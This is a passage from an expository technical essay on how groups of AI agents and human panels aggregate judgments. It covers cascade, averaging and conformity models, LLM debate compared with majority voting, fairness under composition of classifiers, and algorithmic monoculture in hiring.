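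The damage in these models comes from sensible individual decisions that hide information from later people, not from any wish to fit in. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality". He finds that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. The debate procedure of Du and colleagues uses a similar safeguard, in which every copy of the model answers alone before it reads the others' answers.

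Showing people the earlier signals as well as the earlier choices also helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone who decides later can then use all the earlier evidence, so a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the group's choice. By this reasoning, a pipeline whose agents pass on only their verdicts is more prone to cascades than one whose agents pass on what they found. But passing on reasons helps only if they contain something new, and the comments of the three résumé screeners did not.

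### Repeated averaging

People in a cascade choose once, while members of a discussion can change their minds several times. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. Each member has a numerical view, such as an estimate or a probability, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the members' current views:

$$p_i(t+1)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t).$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is member $i$'s view after $t$ rounds and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. Each member's weights add up to 1.

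For example, suppose A gives 80% weight to its own view and 10% each to B's and C's, while B and C each split their weight equally between their own view and A's. If they start at 130, 90 and 80, the first round moves them to 121, 110 and 105. They eventually settle at about 117, compared with a plain average of 100 for their first views.

The final view is always a weighted average of the first views, provided that the network connects everyone and doesn't make views oscillate forever. The weights $s_i$ measure each member's influence, and they satisfy

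$$s_j=\sum_i s_i T_{ij},$$

so a member is influential if influential members listen to it. In the example, A has an influence of 5/7, and B and C have 1/7 each.

These weights also determine how well the group averages out its errors. If the errors in the first views are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the final view has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$. This is the same variance as a plain average of $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ independent views, so $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ is the effective number of votes applied to a different setting. For the three members above, this number is 1.8.

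Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when a very large group of this kind reaches the truth. They assume that each first view equals the truth plus independent noise that averages zero, and prove that the group's final view approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Since the influences add up to 1, the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest influence, so the variance in the formula above vanishes when that influence does. If one member keeps a fixed share of the influence, that share of its error stays in the final view however many others join.

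A hub can produce this failure. Suppose a coordinator averages the views of all $n$ members equally, itself included, while everyone else gives half their weight to their own view and half to the coordinator's. The coordinator's influence is then $n/(3n-2)$, which is 36% in a group of ten and stays above a third however large the group is. A small subgroup can have the same effect as a single hub if everyone gives some weight to its views, even indirectly.

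Members in DeGroot's model are naive because they don't adjust for hearing the same information by several routes. Golub and Jackson show that large groups can reach the truth anyway, if no one is too influential. They also show that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.

But their theorem assumes that the starting views are right on average. Neither weighted nor plain averaging can remove a shared bias, however the network is arranged. This matters for copies of one language model, which may well start with the same bias and seem to average their views. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that five identical agents with different assigned starting views followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly.

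### Members who hold to their first view

In DeGroot's model, members forget where they started. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a pull back towards each member's first view. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives a version that reads, for a single member,

$$y_i(t+1)=(1-\theta_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j(t)+\theta_i\,y_i(0).$$

The weights $W_{ij}$ play the same role as DeGroot's $T_{ij}$, and $y_i(0)$ is the member's first view. The member's stubbornness, $\theta_i$, ranges from 0, where the member follows DeGroot's rule, to 1, where it never changes its view.

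If all members give equal weight to everyone, they settle where $y_i=(1-\theta_i)\bar y+\theta_i\,y_i(0)$, with $\bar y$ the group's average. Averaging this over the members and rearranging gives

$$\bar y=\frac{\sum_i\theta_i\,y_i(0)}{\sum_i\theta_i}.$$

Each member's first estimate counts in proportion to that member's stubbornness. Suppose the truth is 100 and three members start at 105, 130 and 140, an average of 125. If the most accurate member has a stubbornness of 0.6 and the others 0.2, the average moves to 117. If the least accurate member has the 0.6 instead, it moves to 131. If all three are equally stubborn, the average stays at 125, although the members end up closer together.

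If one member has any stubbornness and the rest have none, then under the formula the whole group ends up with that member's first view. Language models may have little stubbornness. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* also fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and found that on average agents gave more than 80% of their weight to the discussion and less than 20% to their first view.

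Neither model can produce every kind of amplification. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that when members only average, no view can move outside the range of the group's initial views. The three screeners who would each have given a 6 alone could therefore not reach 5 or 4 by averaging. To capture such shifts, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a bias term that pushes every agent in one direction in each round, whatever its initial view.

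### Two experiments with people

Two well-known experiments tested whether discussion helps groups of people estimate numbers, and their results seem to conflict. Jan Lorenz and colleagues published the earlier one in 2011 as *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They divided 144 students into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of a border or the number of crimes of a given type. Each student estimated each answer five times and earned money for being close. Between estimates, the students saw nothing, their group's average estimate or every individual estimate in their group. Each group answered two questions under each condition.

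A few enormous guesses can dominate an average. For example, when students estimated the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, their average was 838, but the police had recorded 198. The geometric mean of their estimates, which comes from averaging the logarithms, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured both error and diversity on a logarithmic scale. When students saw others' estimates, they became more confident and their estimates became less diverse, but the group's error did not improve significantly.

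By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for averages, if diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, individual error must have fallen by the same amount. The students who listened therefore did better individually, but the group as a whole did not improve. The group's estimates also became less useful to anyone relying on them, because they clustered more tightly and the truth more often lay near or beyond the edge of the cluster.

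In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Everyone gave a first estimate and two revisions. In the decentralised groups, each person had four contacts and saw their average estimate. In the centralised groups, one person was at the hub and everyone else saw only that person's estimate. People in the control groups saw no one else's estimates.

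The decentralised groups became more accurate, even though their members' estimates also grew more alike. The centralised groups tended to move towards the estimate of the person at the hub, which helped when that estimate lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth and hurt when it didn't. The DeGroot model predicts this movement towards the hub. It doesn't predict the improvement in the decentralised groups, because DeGroot averaging leaves the group's average unchanged when everyone has equal influence.

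Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with accurate first estimates revising them less. These people's views therefore counted for more, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen example where the accurate member was the stubborn one. The network mattered because a hub's position gave it influence whether or not it was accurate, and this could outweigh the influence of the accurate members.

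The difference in networks doesn't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, since Lorenz's groups had no hub either. The students in those groups all saw the same information, which gives everyone equal influence in DeGroot's model. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Lorenz and colleagues judged groups by the average logarithm of their guesses, while the main result of Becker and colleagues concerns the ordinary average. Lorenz and colleagues also had only twelve small groups, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. The link between accuracy and stubbornness may also have been weaker on their questions, because many students probably had little idea how good their guesses were. Together, the experiments suggest that discussion improves a group's estimate when its more accurate members are harder to move, and otherwise mainly makes the members agree.

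### When conformity tips a group

Averaging models suit estimates, but many AI groups choose between options, such as hiring or rejecting an applicant. A model from the physics of magnets describes how such a group can tip towards one side. Each agent chooses $+1$ or $-1$ in every round, and $m(t)$ is the average choice in round $t$. It is 0 when the group splits evenly and 1 when everyone chooses $+1$. For a very large group in which everyone sees everyone else,

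$$m(t+1)=\tanh[\beta(Jm(t)+h)].$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $J$ is the strength of conformity, the pull that the others' average choice exerts on each agent.
- $h$ is the bias that each agent has without any influence from the others. A positive $h$ favours $+1$.
- $\beta$ controls how consistently agents follow these two pulls. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the favoured side.
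- $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1.

The $\tanh$ function follows from how the agents choose. An agent picks $+1$ with probability proportional to $e^{x}$ and $-1$ with probability proportional to $e^{-x}$, where $x = \beta(Jm+h)$. Its average choice is therefore $(e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$, which is $\tanh x$ by definition. A language model picks words by a rule of the same form, with sampling temperature $T$ in place of $1/\beta$. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses this parallel to apply the agent model to AI debates.

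With $J=1$ and a small bias of $h=0.05$, the equation gives:

| $\beta$ | Lean of an agent alone | Lean at which the group settles | Share of the group choosing $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 94% |

In the last row, an agent alone would choose $+1$ about 54% of the time, but 94% of the group ends up choosing it. If the agents first answer alone, the lean goes from 0.07 to 0.19, 0.34, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.81 over the next five rounds. A debate of two or three rounds would therefore stop well short of the final lean.

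The group's behaviour changes at $\beta J=1$. When $m$ is small, $\tanh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so with no bias each round multiplies the lean by about $\beta J$. An accidental majority therefore fades if $\beta J$ is below 1, and grows until nearly everyone has joined it if $\beta J$ is above 1. With a small bias and $\beta J$ below 1, the group settles at a lean of about $\beta h/(1-\beta J)$, which is $1/(1-\beta J)$ times the lean of an agent alone. The group's lean is then twice the lone agent's at $\beta J=0.5$ and, for a very small bias, ten times at $\beta J=0.9$.

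Above the threshold, the group can also get stuck on the side opposite to its members' bias. At $\beta=1.5$, if more than about 58% of agents start on $-1$, the group moves further toward $-1$ and settles at a lean of $-0.82$, even though each agent slightly favours $+1$. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits the same type of equation to AI agents and identifies a range of conformity and bias in which a group can remain opposed to its members' bias.

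A sharp threshold exists only in an infinitely large group. In a small group, the first answers depend partly on chance. At $\beta=1.5$, about 43% of groups of five would start past the tipping point, with at least three agents on $-1$, but almost no group of a thousand would start past it. Small groups therefore tip in different directions, and chance in later rounds can reverse them. Below the threshold, a small group may be unanimous by accident. The average over many runs therefore changes gradually as conformity rises, without a jump at $\beta J=1$. Debates usually have between three and ten agents, so Okawa expects a gradual change in them.

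AI agents can agree almost unanimously without influencing one another, because a large bias $h$ produces the same result as conformity. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with agents that answer alone. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, estimated the two effects separately for several models and found that the bias was much stronger than the influence of neighbours.

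### Majority pressure and shared misconceptions in AI debates

The conformity model takes the pull of the majority as given. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, derive it from an account of how a language model reads a conversation. They suppose that a model first infers an underlying idea, which they call a latent concept, and then writes an answer that fits it. Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ a possible concept and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the answers from the previous round. The model gives each concept a weight proportional to

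$$P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

A model answering alone would use only the first two factors. The product is the effect of the other answers, each of which multiplies the weight as if it were new evidence. Suppose a model answering alone would give odds of 4 to 1 for the right concept, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Two wrong answers make the odds even, three make them 2 to 1 for the wrong concept, and six make them 16 to 1.

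Estornell and Liu prove three main results from this:

- If many answers point to the same concept, that concept comes to determine the next answer completely, and drowns out both the other answers and the question.
- If all agents are copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as copies are added.
- If some agents share a misconception, the expected accuracy of the debate falls as their number rises. A misconception here means that a wrong concept seems to the model to explain most questions of some type better than the right one does.

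These results explain how a debate can become an echo chamber even when no member wants to agree. They don't imply that debate generally makes answers worse, since the group may settle on the right concept. Two of the results concern what happens as numbers grow without limit, so the strength of the majority's pull in a debate of five agents has to be measured.

Estornell and Liu gave models eleven earlier answers and controlled how many of them agreed. The models were more likely to repeat an answer when more of the earlier ones agreed on it. On three of four sets of questions, debate also improved accuracy less when the first answers were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity works badly because it rates almost all calculations as alike.

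To counter these effects, they removed near-duplicate answers between rounds, kept the answers most relevant to the question, and had a model look for errors and correct them. Together, these steps raised accuracy on school exam questions from 74% in an ordinary debate to 79%, using six copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some of the steps lowered accuracy when used alone.

Ordinary debate also did better than single models in most of Estornell and Liu's tests. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% after debating, against 53% for one copy. A mixture of three GPT-3.5 and three weaker Mistral agents scored only 56%, so variety didn't make up for the loss of ability. But Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a majority vote on the first answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

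### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with majority voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model at a time. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy and a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. Debates in which every copy read all the others' answers averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the same kind of debate 69.3% after two rounds and 67.6% after five. Debates that passed through a central agent did worst, averaging 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama after two rounds, which was below a single copy of the same model.

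Choi and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. In their model, an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

Suppose five agents each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right, so each agent will add three right balls and two wrong ones. Six of its ten balls are then right, and the probability is still 0.6. In a particular debate the belief might rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.3, but the rises and falls balance out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The theorem applies whenever each agent's belief equals the average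 belief of those it listens to, as it does for identical agents that all hear one another.

Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all the benefit comes from voting. In the example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but a majority vote is right 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all updated on the same five answers and tend to be wrong together. Under these assumptions, debating before a vote makes the vote slightly less accurate.

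The theorem depends on agents treating right and wrong answers alike. An agent in this model only counts answers and never notices that one argument is better than another. Choi and colleagues offer their own measurements as support and describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. For some of the questions it was, but not for all. The following figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, in debates where all five agents read one another:

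| | Arithmetic | School maths | Formal logic | Medicine | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 81.4% | 87.1% | 49.1% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Round 1 | 54.0% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Round 2 | 48.8% | 72.7% | 44.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Round 3 | 48.8% | 72.4% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| Round 4 | 48.6% | 72.9% | 41.6% | 80.2% | 83.4% |
| Round 5 | 49.4% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 80.2% | 83.4% |

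On formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405, or from 311 to 255 correct answers across 126 questions and five agents. The agents' answers to the same question are correlated, so chance alone can cause large swings. But even if every debate had ended with all five agents agreeing on a randomly chosen side, the standard deviation of the overall change would be at most about five percentage points, and the actual fall was nearly nine. With seven sets of questions, one such result could still be due to chance.

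The arithmetic results are harder to explain as chance. Round 1 seems to mean the answers after the first exchange, since a vote on the agents' separate answers was right 99% of the time, which would be very unlikely if each agent were right only 54% of the time. If so, reading one another's answers cut the agents' accuracy from about 81% to 54% in one step, and the comparison between rounds leaves out this drop, the largest change. On medicine and common sense, accuracy barely moved, as the theorem predicts.

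Choi and colleagues tested the theorem more directly on formal logic, in debates where each agent read only some of the others. They reran the next round five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 38.6%, from 40.0% to 41.0% and from 37.1% to 37.9% in the three rounds tested. These changes are small and, if anything, upward, so the decline in the other debates may depend on how many answers each agent reads. The theorem is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show that debate is neutral in practice.

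Departures from neutrality can also favour the right answer. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 32 agents, each of which had seen the worked solution to a different mathematics problem. On questions with two possible answers, agents with the right answer influenced the others more than agents with the wrong one, and majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. These agents had different information to share, whereas the copies in the debates of Choi and colleagues differed only in their random draws from the same model.

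The comparison between voting and debate also depends on how researchers extract the final answers. When Choi and colleagues told agents to mark their final answer clearly, a vote scored 94.0% on school mathematics and a two-round debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction rule that Du and colleagues had used, debate appeared better, scoring 75.3% to the vote's 67.0%. Some of debate's advantage in earlier work may therefore come from agents learning to state their answers in a form that is easier to extract.

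Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate improve accuracy. In one version, they looked up the right answers and froze any agent that had reached one, so that only mistaken agents could change. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in the matching ordinary debate. This is the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which only correct members are stubborn, and it requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, raised the two-round average over all seven sets from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% that the same model reached by voting without discussion.

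## Why fair components can add up to an unfair system

The panels and debates described so far produce one answer to one question, but decisions about people often combine in other ways. A job seeker needs an offer from only one of many employers, while a prospective student needs both a place at a university and the money to pay for it. Such systems can violate a definition of fairness even when every component meets it.

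Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the systematic study of this problem. They work mainly with individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For a given task, a number $D(u,v)$ between 0 and 1 states how much two people $u$ and $v$ differ in the ways that matter. A classifier, here a program that accepts or rejects people, accepts them with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$. It is individually fair if, for every pair,

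$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v).$$

The main practical obstacle to using this definition is that someone has to supply $D$. Group fairness instead compares averages across groups. The version Dwork and Ilvento use requires equally qualified people from different groups to have the same average chance of acceptance, though individual chances within a group may differ.

Testing each component separately can give false reassurance, because components that are fair in isolation may still form an unfair system. It can also raise a false alarm, because components that look unfair in isolation can form a fair one.

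### One offer among many, or every screen in a row

Suppose ten employers independently consider two applicants, and each employer gives one applicant a 10% chance of an offer and the other a 15% chance. If the applicants' qualifications differ by $D=0.05$, every employer is just within the limit. But their chances of getting at least one offer are

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.85^{10}\approx 80\%,$$

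so a gap of 5 percentage points has become one of 15.

The same thing happens when people must pass every stage. If one applicant has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent screens and another has an 80% chance, the first passes all three with probability $0.9^3\approx 73\%$ and the second with probability $0.8^3\approx 51\%$. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 22.

Suppose two identical components decide independently, and each accepts person $u$ with probability $p_u$ and person $v$ with probability $p_v$. The gap between the two people's chances of at least one acceptance is $(p_u-p_v)(2-p_u-p_v)$, and the gap between their chances of passing both is $(p_u-p_v)(p_u+p_v)$. Compared with using a single component, requiring only one acceptance therefore widens the gap if $p_u+p_v<1$, and requiring both widens it if $p_u+p_v>1$.

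As employers are added, the gap grows and then shrinks, because eventually almost everyone gets an offer. In the first example it peaks at about 16 points with eight employers and falls below 4 points with thirty. Dwork and Ilvento therefore expect more trouble in college admissions and lending, where people usually make fewer than ten applications, than in advertising, where the same decision recurs many times. The first example also assumes that both applicants apply to all ten employers. If two equally qualified applicants each have a 10% chance per employer, but one can apply to only five and the other to ten, their chances of getting at least one offer are 41% and 65%.

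Components can also be fair by different standards. Suppose a university admits two equally able students, and its aid office gives each of them a 40% chance of a full grant. Both offices have treated the students alike. But if one student has family money and the other can't attend without the grant, the first has a 100% chance of attending and the second has a 40% chance.

Group fairness can fail even when individuals' chances of acceptance move closer together. Suppose two groups are equally qualified. Everyone in the first has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of the second are certain to get in and the other half have a 50% chance, so both groups average 75%. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. The system therefore fails the group test, even though no two people's chances are further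 apart than before.

Ranking systems have a similar problem, because they often multiply scores from several models. Suppose one model scores two items from group A at 0.9 and 0.1, a second model scores them at 0.1 and 0.9, and both models score two items from group B at 0.7 and 0.6. Each model ranks one A item first and the other last, which is roughly balanced. But the products are 0.09 for both A items and 0.49 and 0.36 for the B items, so the combined system ranks both A items below both B items. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Sinha and Beutel, 2021) gives conditions under which the fairness of separate ranking models does carry over to the combined system.

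### Measuring the gap as a ratio

Part of the problem is measuring unfairness as the difference between similar people's chances of acceptance. When acceptance is rare, these differences are all small, so a classifier can pass a fairness test while giving some people no chance. If 100 universities decide independently, and each gives one applicant a 1% chance and a similar applicant no chance, the gap at each university is only one percentage point. But the first applicant has a 63% chance of getting in somewhere, while the second has none.

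Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, studies a definition that limits the ratio of two people's chances instead:

$$p_u\le p_v\,e^{d(u,v)}.$$

He proves that when people need one acceptance from several independent classifiers, the ratio for the whole system never exceeds the largest ratio any single classifier allows. With the ten employers, the ratio falls from $15/10=1.5$ at each employer to $80/65\approx 1.23$ overall. When people must pass every stage, the limits $d$ add up, so the ratios multiply. The three screens have a ratio of 1.125 each and 1.42 together. The ratio still grows, but a designer who knows each component's limit can calculate the worst case.

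However, the result depends on whether we count acceptances or rejections. The applicant with the lower chance of acceptance is 1.06 times as likely as the other to be turned down by any one employer, but 1.77 times as likely to be turned down by all ten, because the ratios multiply with each rejection. A ratio-based rule makes composition more predictable, but it doesn't protect people equally well against total exclusion unless it also limits the ratio of rejections.

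### Two fair advertisers and one slot

Components can interfere with each other even when they perform unrelated tasks. Dwork and Ilvento consider a web page with room for one advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid for that space when someone visits. Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids half the time for each. Whenever the seller bids, it outbids the employer. It bids 60% of the time for the first visitor and 20% for the second, because the first is more likely to buy. The first visitor then sees the job advertisement with probability $0.4\times 0.5=20\%$ and the second with probability $0.8\times 0.5=40\%$.

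Neither advertiser has broken its own fairness rule. The employer treated the two visitors identically, and the seller treated them differently for a reason relevant to selling household goods. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method of resolving competing bids prevents all such cases. For any two tasks whose measures of similarity are not all-or-nothing, some pair of individually fair classifiers becomes unfair when the two compete. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, but Dwork and Ilvento also cite field studies of job advertising that found this kind of effect.

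They offer a simple remedy called RandomizeThenClassify:

1. Pick one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor.
2. Let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement.

If each advertiser has an even chance of being picked, both visitors see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The advertisers don't have to cooperate or change their classifiers, because the web page can run the lottery. But more slots stay empty. The first visitor now sees an advertisement 55% of the time, down from 80%.

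The employer could instead try to correct the imbalance by itself, but this can hide the problem. If the seller bids heavily for new mothers, the employer will reach too few women. The employer can bid more for women in general until it again reaches men and women at equal average rates, but it will mostly reach women without children. New mothers will still not see the advertisement, and this would not show up in a check by gender alone.

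Their example of an unfair component in a fair system involves a school soccer team and an orchestra that practise at the same time. Soccer trials come first, and anyone who makes the team can't join the orchestra. Suppose two students are equally good musicians, but one has a 50% chance of making the soccer team and the other has no chance. If the orchestra accepts each student who turns up 60% of the time, the soccer player has a 30% overall chance of joining it and the other student has a 60% chance. The orchestra can correct this by turning away the second student half the time without an audition, which brings both chances to 30%. Someone who examined only the orchestra would see it accept one student 60% of the time and an equally good one 30% of the time. The fix works by lowering the second student's chances, and it requires the orchestra to know how likely each student is to turn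 up.

### Pipelines in which people drop out

In most of these examples, a component judges each person without regard to who else is being considered. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study pipelines in which some people drop out at each stage and a later stage compares those who remain. For example, a company might hire a team and later promote its best performer. The hiring is fair if similar candidates have similar chances of joining the team, and the promotion appears fair if similar members of the same team have similar chances of promotion.

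Even when both conditions hold, equally able people can receive completely different treatment. Suppose the company divides equally able candidates into two teams and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire, so everyone has a 50% chance of a job. It then promotes everyone if it hired the first team and no one if it hired the second. Each stage gives everyone in it the same chance, but the chance of promotion once hired is 100% for the first team and 0% for the second, which is the largest gap possible.

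This can't happen when the stages are independent. If people must pass $k$ independent stages, the final gap is at most $k$ times the largest gap at any one stage, so small gaps at a few stages add up to a fairly small final gap. The pipeline has no such limit because the check on the second stage compares only people in the same team, and the candidates treated so differently are never in the same team.

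A well-meant policy can produce a milder version of this unfairness. Suppose a company has trouble keeping employees from a minority group, so it places its most talented minority recruits together for mutual support and spreads talented majority recruits across the other teams. The minority recruits now compete with one another for promotion and bonuses. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two teams of five, each with a bonus pool of 100. Two people on the stronger team with a qualification score of 0.8 receive 35 each. An equally qualified person on the weaker team receives 57, and a teammate with a score of 0.6 receives 36.

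Splitting up the talented minority recruits doesn't reliably solve the problem. If everyone in a team gets the same bonus, based on the team's average, members of the stronger team receive 60 each and members of the weaker team 40. A talented person in the weaker team then loses out. So whether a way of forming teams is fair depends on how the company will later reward the teams, which the people doing the hiring may not know.

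Dwork and colleagues respond by designing the first stage to work with a family of later rules. If a later rule judges each person without regard to the rest of the team, any individually fair selection is enough. If it considers the team, similar candidates also need similar chances of being placed with the same teammates. Dwork and colleagues give selection methods that achieve this for rules under which swapping one team member for a similar person changes little. The idea also applies when a language model picks the best résumé from a batch. An applicant's result depends on who else is in the batch, so the way an earlier program forms the batches can make the outcome unfair.

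### When every firm rejects the same people

The ten employers in the first example made independent decisions. If they all used one screening model and followed its verdicts, the two applicants' chances of getting any offer would fall from 65% and 80% to 10% and 15%. The gap between them would shrink from 15 points back to 5, but far more people would get no offer at all.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if the decision-makers failed people independently. If ten employers each reject 85% of applicants, independent decisions would leave about 20% with no offer, while one shared model would leave 85% with none, a ratio of 4.3.

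This measure describes how bad outcomes are distributed across people, not how many there are. Every employer rejects the same number of applicants in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no change. But if failure means rejection, a high ratio can have an innocent explanation, because independent employers would also all reject someone who lacks a required licence. We need measurements to find out whether real models' mistakes fall on the same people.

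### When a more accurate model makes hiring worse

A shared model can also reduce the quality of the people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a slightly more accurate algorithm. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

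Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one of the standard models of noisy ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is one half for the recruiters, they put the best candidate first 57% of the time. Let the algorithm do so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

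| This firm uses | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.39 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Their hires then average 6.19, compared with 6.21 if neither had adopted it. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that candidate, whereas two recruiters are less likely to make the same mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.6% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use recruiters.

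The loss in this example is tiny, about 0.3%, and occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm were less accurate, at least one firm would do better to keep its recruiter, and if it were more accurate, the added accuracy would make up for the lost independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with normally distributed errors in which the loss is about 4%.

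The general theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. And the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor is less accurate. Not every kind of error satisfies these conditions. Under another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In a simulation with fifteen candidates and errors that are more often extreme, a firm did better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

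Kleinberg and Raghavan use "social welfare" to mean the total value of the people hired, as the employers see it. This total doesn't include the applicants' own interests.

### Why the average applicant may gain

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a large market in which applicants have preferences among firms and firms have a limited number of places. Applicants' welfare depends on how much they like the firm they are matched with. In this model, a shared algorithm tends to select weaker applicants than independent evaluations do, but matches more applicants with their first choice.

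Suppose 100 equally able applicants compete for 25 places at each of two firms, half of them prefer each firm, and their scores are random. If the firms share one score, both will accept the top 50 applicants, who can all go to the firm they prefer. If the firms score independently, an applicant may do well at one and badly at the other, and each firm has to make offers to about 29 applicants to fill its 25 places. On average, about 29 people then get the firm they prefer and 21 settle for the other. Fifty people are hired either way, but those hired are happier on average with the shared score.

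This doesn't conflict with the concern about exclusion, because the two cases differ in what is fixed. In Peng and Garg's market, the firms fill a set number of places, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. In the ten-employer example, each firm accepts a fixed share of applicants, as a lender might if it approves everyone above a certain score. A shared model can greatly increase the number of people whom every firm rejects.

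Some applicants can also be worse off even when the average applicant gains. If the shared model scores a strong applicant too low, every firm sees that same low score, whereas independent firms would each have made their own assessment. On the other hand, extra applications are of little use when all firms see the same score, so people who can't submit many are at less of a disadvantage than they would be with independent firms.

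A shared algorithm lowers the quality of the people hired because independent evaluations contain more information. With many firms, nearly every applicant gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck no longer separates them and ability matters more. This holds only if extreme errors are rare. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm could use the same information by combining many independent estimates into one score. In its simulations, this combined algorithm selected the best applicants, followed closely by independent algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. The combined algorithm's advantage would shrink if the models in it made the same mistakes.

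The same work argues that the option to share an algorithm can do only modest harm if firms choose rationally whether to adopt it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model. Both arguments concern total welfare, which can fall only slightly even when the few people whom a shared model wrongly rejects everywhere lose a lot.

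### Components that read one another's reasons

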